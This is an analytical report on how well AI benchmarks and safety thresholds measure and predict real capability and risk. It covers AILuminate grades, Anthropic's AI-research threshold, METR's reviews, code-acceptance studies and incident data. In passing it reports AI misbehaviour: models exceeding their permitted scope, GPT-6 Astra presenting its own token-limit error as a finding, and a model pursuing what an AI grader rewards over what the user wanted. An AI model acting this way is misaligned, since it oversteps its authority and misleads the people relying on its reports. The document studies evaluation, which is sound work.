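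MLCommons still lists the safety benchmark as version 1.0, with the same grading scale, and has added results for French. A "Very Good" in the English table therefore means that a model is much safer than a good small open model from 2024. MLCommons describes the grades as signs of relative safety, and in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* it tells buyers not to rely on them alone. A grade would be much more useful over time if it were always published with its date and the two violation rates it is based on.

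A draft companion test, AILuminate Jailbreak 0.5, instead uses the system's own behaviour without an attack as its reference. It measures how much safety worsens when testers try to get round the system's refusals. This measure is useful for studying defences but risky for choosing a product. A system whose violation rate rises from 20% to 22% has worsened less than one whose rate rises from 1% to 6%, but it is far less safe under attack.

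### Tests that can only rule danger out

AI developers also use cut scores in their safety frameworks, which are company policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. A developer cannot easily test whether a model could automate the company's research department, but it can set easier tasks that any such model should be able to do. A model that fails these tasks is probably below the dangerous level, but passing does not settle whether a model is dangerous, because the tasks test only prerequisites.

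Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model passed some of Anthropic's cut-offs on AI research tasks. Each cut-off represents an amount of human working time. On one task, which asks the model to speed up a piece of code, a 4-fold gain counted as one hour of work, a 200-fold gain as eight hours and a 300-fold gain as 40 hours. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold gain. It also met the 40-hour cut-off on a forecasting task, but missed the one for writing a compiler, scoring 77.2% against a required 90%.

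Even here, the result could depend on the scaffold. On the code task, the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold, short of the eight-hour line, and 427-fold with an experimental one, well past the 40-hour line.

Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that its models were below the threshold, and did not use them for its decision. When a rule-out test saturates, the developer can no longer use it to argue that its model is safe, but saturation does not show that the model is dangerous.

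Anthropic bases its cut-offs for biological and chemical risks on both fixed scores and human performance. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it counted a result as notable if the model scored above 0.80 on long virology tasks, matched the experts' average of 0.221 on a virology question set, or beat the 75th percentile of 57 specialists on a biological design task. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long tasks and 0.58 on the question set, and it passed the 75th percentile on the design task.

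A test's imprecision matters more when a score is close to the threshold. Anthropic had just updated the virology questions to work with newer models, and the update reversed the order of two of those models. Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. Both scores were far above the threshold of 0.221, so no decision depended on the change. A shift of the same size could have put Mythos 5.1 below the threshold on the long task where it scored 0.81.

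Cut-offs based on human performance stay the same when other models improve, unlike AILuminate's. But a model does not necessarily become dangerous at the point where it performs as well as an average expert. Anthropic treats these results as one part of a wider assessment in which experts also try to get harmful help from the model.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

The threshold that mattered most in 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways to cross it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely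 to bring further acceleration.

To reach the cut-off, the new pace must be double the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Equal multiplications of the effective scale of training count as equal progress, so a year at double the pace multiplies that scale by as much as two normal years would. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies it by 9, so a year at double the pace multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

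Anthropic applied this threshold, or an earlier wording of it, throughout 2026:

| Model or subject | Conclusion | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Not crossed | Survey of 16 employees |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Not crossed, with less confidence than before | Daily use; human researchers behind the gains |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Not crossed | Lower scores than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test |
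| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed | No lasting doubling due to AI; not close to replacing researchers |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Not crossed, but "uncertain" | Judgement about this model |
| The company's progress (10 November) | Met | Expected future models and overall pace |

Anthropic (2026) makes the case for Sonnet 5 in that model's system card by comparing it with Mythos 5. This shortcut is reasonable, but it is only as reliable as the judgement about Mythos 5.

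### The survey that replaced the tests

METR criticised the February decision in May 2026, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Most of Anthropic's automated tests were saturated, so it had relied mainly on a survey that asked employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people could all have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", since the survey was supposed to show that the risk was very low.

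The survey's wording also favoured a reassuring result. Anthropic told employees in the title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and used a heading to ask about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and in its original review METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that the follow-up put strong pressure on anyone, but pointed out that following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias the result.

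METR's most important objection was to the argument's logic. A model that cannot replace researchers may still pose much of the danger, because it could speed research up dramatically, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. That evidence was not available when Anthropic first had to decide, which limits how much such evidence can help in deciding about the next model.

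Anthropic's April survey on Mythos Preview had 18 participants. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffold. Unlike in February, Anthropic did not follow up on the answers, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. The April results look like a sharp change from the zero it reported in February, but hardly any change from the five doubtful answers it had before the February follow-up.

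Anthropic put more weight on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The officer concluded from daily use and conversations with staff that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that the basis for this judgement is hard to show to outsiders. The card includes examples of the model's failures, such as a tutorial in which a user kept finding factual errors after asking for two checks.

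### From "not crossed" to "met"

In April, Anthropic could not use the slope ratio of its internal capability index to determine whether a model had crossed the threshold, because it attributed the recent jump in scores to human research. Anthropic also pointed out that the ratio measures past progress, even though the threshold is about future progress. A model's scores reflect the research that went into building it, and its own contribution to research affects only the scores of later models.

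Anthropic also tried to estimate AI's effect on overall progress by asking employees how much more productive it made them. Their estimate for Mythos Preview was about four times, and Anthropic calculated that overall progress would double only if the figure were roughly 40. By October, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet METR estimated that progress had nearly doubled. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, and AI may not explain the whole acceleration, but the mismatch means Anthropic's April calculation probably overestimated the productivity gain needed to double progress.

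By the autumn, the estimates were very close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

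METR's estimate for October, 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, does not settle the question either. If the interval is read loosely as a range of probabilities, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. A company would treat that as a crossing if it acts unless it is confident of being below the threshold, but not if it acts only once it is confident of being above it. The policy's definition of the threshold does not specify how confident Anthropic must be, so people can agree on the data and disagree on whether the threshold has been crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought it already had been.

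Zinner traces how Anthropic changed its position in successive versions of the documents for its stock market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had placed that model below the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the listing document is about where the company's research is heading.

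Deciding based on expectations makes sense for this kind of risk, because a company that waits for benchmark scores to confirm a faster trend will act only after the research behind it is finished. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than trends. Anthropic had METR remove forecasts for future models from its report, and Zinner notes that the filing does not name the models, the amount of acceleration or the date. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on 5 November co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

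### What crossing the line requires, and who can move it

A cut score also needs a consequence. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, fund ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security that could withstand the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. Before February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Declaring the threshold met in November 2026 therefore commits the company to less than it would have a year earlier.

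Anthropic also revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in a policy version issued in May 2026, one of five that took effect between February and July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold had covered AI that can "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold, but thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it might well have crossed the old one. A "not crossed" result from February and one from August are therefore based on different thresholds.

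In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If he is right, thresholds work more as prompts for judgement than as rules. Developers can have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as learning that a definition was too broad. But a revision is most convincing when the developer makes it before a model gets close to the threshold and reports how current models would have fared under both wordings.

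### Whether the cut-offs will mean the same in two years

The revised weapons threshold compares a model's help with what a well-funded team could do in a world with only the AI models of 2023. Because that date is fixed, the comparison should remain useful as models improve. If the baseline instead included last year's models, which might already give attackers a lot of help, each new model might add only a little, and none would ever seem to reach the threshold.

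Anthropic's AI research threshold is less stable. The fastest progress Anthropic saw without AI help will not change, but Anthropic has to guess how fast progress would be today without that help. Guessing will get harder as fewer researchers work without AI. The index Anthropic uses to measure the pace of progress also changes as new benchmarks are added.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses 2024 as its fixed date. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their situation in 2024. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to produce an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. Anyone applying this test in 2028 would need a scale with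 equal intervals to decide which improvement is as large as the step from o1 to o3. A company progressing 1.9 times as fast as before would be almost at Anthropic's threshold but far below this one for "Critical".

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is exact, and a developer can check a model against it before running any benchmarks. But the same number of operations will correspond to a different level of ability in two years. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model trained just under the threshold in two years would be as capable as one trained today with nine times as much computing.

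The Act also lets the European Commission designate models on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A count of 10,000 users will also mean the same thing from year to year, but more models will reach it as more businesses adopt AI.

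These figures are based on a relative standard. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As other models improve, an unchanged model moves further from meeting this definition, even if it could do as much harm as before. By contrast, an unchanged chatbot's AILuminate grade gets worse as other models improve.

The Commission can adjust the computing limit to account for better algorithms and hardware. To keep the limit at the same level of ability, it would need to know how much ability a given amount of computing produces each year, which requires a benchmark whose scores are comparable across years.

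## Whether scores predict anything outside the test

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a result outside the test, called the external criterion. A university might compare entrance exam scores with students' final degree results. An employer could compare models' scores on a coding benchmark with how much code from each model its engineers keep.

A good criterion matters to the people who use the score, and evaluators have to measure it separately from the score. If the same AI judge marks both the benchmark and the real work, its preferences will affect both results and make them agree more than they should. The criterion also has to vary among the models. If clients reject every model's work, evaluators can't use those decisions to tell which benchmark ranks the models best. The close fit between the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons is not evidence of predictive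 validity in this sense, because both come from tests.

### Shared trends and narrow ranges

Most things that people measure about AI models have risen since 2023, so almost any two of them correlate strongly across models from several years. Suppose a benchmark score *s* and the share *c* of models' work that clients accept both have a correlation of 0.9 with release date *d*. Even if only the date connected them, they would have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. The partial correlation shows what remains when the date is held fixed:

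$$r_{sc \mid d} = \frac{r_{sc} - r_{sd}\,r_{cd}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sd}^2)(1 - r_{cd}^2)}}$$

If the observed correlation between score and accepted work is 0.85, the partial correlation is (0.85 − 0.81)/0.19, or about 0.21. The score would then help little in choosing between two models released in the same month.

Adjusting for release date can be too strict for forecasting the next few years. Newer models may do better work because they are more capable, and the adjustment removes that effect too. In this example, though, a forecaster could do nearly as well using release dates as using benchmark scores.

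Correlations also shrink when the models are close together. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the five leading models between 166 and 169 on the ECI, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Suppose that across all models since 2023 the standard deviation is 14 points and the ECI has a correlation of 0.9 with accepted work. If *u* is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 0.1, the correlation among the leaders should be about

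$$\frac{r u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{0.19 + 0.0081}} \approx 0.20$$

The formula assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter everywhere. If both quantities also follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two random models does better work about 86% of the time in the full group, but only about 56% among the leaders. The correlation can therefore be low among the leaders even when it is high overall. The correlation among the leaders is also hard to measure, because with five models even a value of 0.85 would not be statistically significant.

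### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart say that each model received about the same context as a new employee, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

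*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models on the share of the requirements for an employee's work that they met, where 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Models may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones, so a score of 65% does not mean that a task is two-thirds automated. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low token limit that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Somebody who had to find and correct that mistake might not have saved much time.

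*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the ECI. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the ECI but level with it on the work tasks.

Such mismatches are expected between models with such close scores, so they don't show that the ECI generally fails to predict how well models do real work. In October, open-weight models, which usually score lower on benchmarks, struggled even with Epoch AI's well-defined tasks. But Epoch AI could not have determined from the ECI alone which of the two leading models to use in November.

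If the November average gave equal weight to 11 tasks, a single task could account for at most 9 points of the 17-point gap, so Astra must have trailed on at least two. Another set of 11 tasks could still produce quite a different gap. The standard is also specific to one organisation. Fable 5.1 lost credit for a cluttered chart that did not suit Epoch AI's style, a fault that may not matter to an accountant.

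Other evidence about the two models varies with the kind of work. The company Every tried GPT-6.2 Astra on its own work and reports that nobody on its 30-person team loved it, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Several mathematicians and engineers quoted in the same post found it the best model they had used for hard problems. OpenAI puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Fable's score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks, which could explain part of the gap.

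Epoch AI also removed one task from its trial, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Hong and colleagues report that the organisation now partly automates this task in its daily work. That change is stronger evidence of usefulness than any of the percentages. But removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average down, so it can't show how fast models are improving at Epoch AI's work as a whole.

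### Code that maintainers would accept

SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if it passes hidden tests. Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project's code, also care whether the fix is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break other features.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the difference. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of its 500 problems. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

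The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections of AI code must reflect differences of opinion between reviewers. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the hidden tests (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points below without it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

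Code became more acceptable as test scores rose over the whole period, but acceptance may have risen more slowly than scores. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year less than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR included only the best models of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), so there is little evidence that the gap is widening. Test scores were a poor guide to code quality when models had similar scores. The maintainers received 61 test-passing changes from GPT-5 and 60 from Claude Opus 4, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

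The criterion in this study partly depended on the score, because METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. A model's unadjusted acceptance rate could therefore never exceed its pass rate. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes for 27 problems, and they found only one problem where the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change. With such a small sample, the true share of problems with this error could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that hidden tests can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one specific change.

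Unlike most human contributors, the models also could not revise their code after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It suggests that a future study compare how long people and AI agents take to reach a finished change, including rounds of review. That would be a better measure for an employer, who also pays for the reviewer's time.

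In June 2026 Cognition, which makes a coding agent, published FrontierCode, a benchmark built around the maintainers' standard. Senior maintainers wrote its criteria. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part. By November OpenAI was quoting results on version 2.0 when it launched new models. FrontierCode is probably closer to what maintainers want than hidden tests alone. But developers can now train models to meet its criteria, so somebody will have to ask maintainers again whether the scores match their decisions.

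### Whether developers save time

Code that maintainers accept may still take longer to produce with AI than without it. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a trial in early 2025 in which METR randomly chose, for each task, whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The result surprised METR and many other experts because the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own.

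That trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it covered the tools of February to June 2025. METR started a second experiment that August, with more developers and newer tools, and METR (2026) gives estimates for two groups:

| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | not given here |
| Returning participants, later experiment | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
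| New recruits, later experiment | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reports a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, ranging from 5% to 25% depending on the context.

METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data unreliable. Bowley explains that some developers had come to depend on AI so much that they would not take part in a comparison that required working without it. If these developers benefit most from AI, leaving them out makes the speed-up look too small. METR thinks AI probably did make developers faster by late 2025, but could not determine by how much. Bowley criticises posts that present the 18% as the study's finding.

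These experiments show that people don't always save time when they use models with high benchmark scores, but they can't show whether higher-scoring models save more time than lower-scoring ones. Each experiment estimates the average effect of the tools used at the time. Scores and the estimated benefit both rose from the first experiment to the second, but with only two periods and partly different participants, nobody can separate the effect of better models from everything else that changed.

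A more direct test would assign each task at random to one of several models with different scores. If the scores predict productivity, developers should finish faster with the higher-scoring models. Nobody would have to work without AI, which was the problem that ended METR's second experiment.

### Professional tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers a much wider range of work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, from 44 occupations. Examples include writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on real or realistic pieces of work. Expert graders compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as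 or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

The Remote Labor Index, published the same autumn, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

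Both tests used human graders and work by professionals, yet the best result on one was 19 times the best result on the other. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that models did well on GDPval when a single prompt gave them all the context they needed. Freelance projects often require video, three-dimensional models or several types of files that have to fit together. A company can therefore reach very different conclusions about AI's usefulness depending on which test it uses as the criterion.

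More recent results are higher. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these figures for the Remote Labor Index:

| Model | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The three newer models also had better scaffolds, so not all of the improvement since launch comes from the models. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is at least 2.4 standard errors, even if the two models succeeded on entirely different projects. Opus 4.8's five-project lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be luck.

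OpenAI now uses an internal successor called GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that OpenAI's models improved, but outsiders can't use the result to choose between them and Anthropic's.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are useful for checking simpler benchmarks because employers care more about human judgements of professional work than about exam questions. But both are benchmarks with fixed tasks, and no client pays for the AI's work, asks for changes or suffers from its mistakes. Replacing the human graders with AI models, as Artificial Analysis does in its version of GDPval, makes testing cheaper but makes the result less like a real employer's decision. In Epoch AI's November trial, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better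 human work.

Records of everyday use are closer to the outcomes that benchmark scores are meant to predict, but they are harder to interpret. Naam compares time horizons predicted from benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. By Naam's estimates, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The predicted horizons were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

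Part of the gap may come from the timings, since METR's contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers on a few tasks. If the same ratio applied here, the 33-fold gap at OpenAI would shrink to roughly 2- to 7-fold. Company staff also choose which tasks to give to AI. If they choose harder ones as models improve, the success rate in such records could stay flat.

### Safety scores and failures in use

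The natural outcome to check a safety score against is how often the model causes harm in real use. To test whether scores predict this, a researcher would rank several models by score, rank them again by harmful failures per million uses after release, and compare the two rankings.

Some tests are created after the failures they are meant to detect. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permitted scope, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than GPT-6 Astra. Recreating the conditions of a known failure is a sensible way to design a test, but the result doesn't count as a prediction of that failure. Evidence of prediction would have to come from later use, for instance if Sol went beyond its instructions more often than Astra in comparable jobs.

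Claude Mythos 5's attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges show that a simulation can bring out behaviour that has also affected a real target. Because there was only one original incident, they can't show whether the simulations rank different models correctly.

Serious failures are usually too rare for such a check. Suppose model A causes a serious failure once per million uses and model B twice. After ten million uses of each, we would expect about 10 failures from A and 20 from B. The difference is

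$$\frac{20 - 10}{\sqrt{20 + 10}} \approx 1.8$$

standard errors, which is still not quite statistically significant. If people reported only a tenth of the failures, the expected counts would be 1 and 2, and the comparison would be practically useless.

Uneven reporting can even reverse the order. Companies that keep detailed logs of what their AI agents do will notice more failures than people who use a chatbot at home:

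| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual failures in ten million uses | 10 | 20 |
| Share that users notice and report | 50% | 20% |
| Reported failures | 5 | 4 |

Incident counts also need to be divided by the amount of use, because a popular model tends to have more reported failures than an obscure one, even if it is safer.

Safeguards make it even harder to compare test results with real incidents. A developer that finds dangerous behaviour in testing may add filters, restrict access or retrain the model. The model with the worst test result could then cause the fewest incidents because the developer acted on that result. Hospitals have the same difficulty when they check a risk score against deaths, because doctors give more treatment to the patients with the highest scores.

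Mowshowitz notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A test of that model without safeguards would give both the same score, but their rates of misuse could be very different. Comparing their incident records might show how much the safeguards help, if researchers could adjust for differences between the two groups of users.

Developers could get more informative data by recording what a model tries to do before a safeguard stops it. They could publish the number of blocked actions per use alongside pre-release test results. OpenAI's simulations of its internal coding traffic could support this check, since the company can later compare the behaviour it forecast with what its agents did. Such records would still miss failures that the monitoring did not detect.

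Evaluators cannot responsibly wait for real-world outcomes to learn whether a test predicts how much a model helps with weapons, so Anthropic asked experts to work on realistic scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without AI would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

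This exercise is closer to the feared outcome than a multiple-choice test, because it involves people using the model on a long task. But the participants' statements may be unreliable, since the developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. A control group without the model would give a better estimate of how much it helped.

A safety score may also predict one kind of good behaviour but not another. Mowshowitz quotes "alignment" scores from the research firm SemiAnalysis of 37.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 9.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the improvement came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz still considers the model badly aligned, partly because it seems to pursue what an AI grader will reward and can neglect what the user wanted. Both views may be right, since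 a hospital might care most about permissions and personal data, while a programmer might have more trouble with an agent that expands its own task.

### Using scores to choose a model

Within one field, benchmark scores can still narrow the choice of model. METR says its maintainer study is no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models. A company looking for a coding assistant can reasonably rule out one that solves 20% of the problems on a sound, recent test when others solve 70%. Trying dozens of models on real work would be wasteful when published scores already show such large differences.

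But the final choice is usually between a few models with similar scores, where the scores are least informative. The details of the job matter more here, including the company's existing software, how much context it can give the model and how much time its staff have for checking. A small trial can include all of these. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher picked three tasks that people had done at Epoch AI and spent 30–60 minutes on each trying to get AI agents to do it. The article describes this as an underrated way to judge AI's effect on real jobs.

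A small trial can reveal typical mistakes but can't reliably rank similar models. Suppose a company tries two models on 30 of its past tasks, and staff judge the results without knowing which model produced them. The models do equally well on 18 tasks, A does better on 9 and B on 3. Two equally good models would split the other 12 tasks at least this unevenly about 15% of the time. If the models cost the same and switching is easy, choosing A is still reasonable. If a mistake could injure a patient, the company needs a larger trial, with enough difficult cases to show how each model fails.

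A local trial also goes out of date when the developer releases a new model or the company changes its scaffold. Keeping the tasks private and saving the old outputs makes the trial easier to repeat. The same graders can then mark old and new outputs together, without knowing which is which, so that a change in their standards doesn't look like a change in the models.
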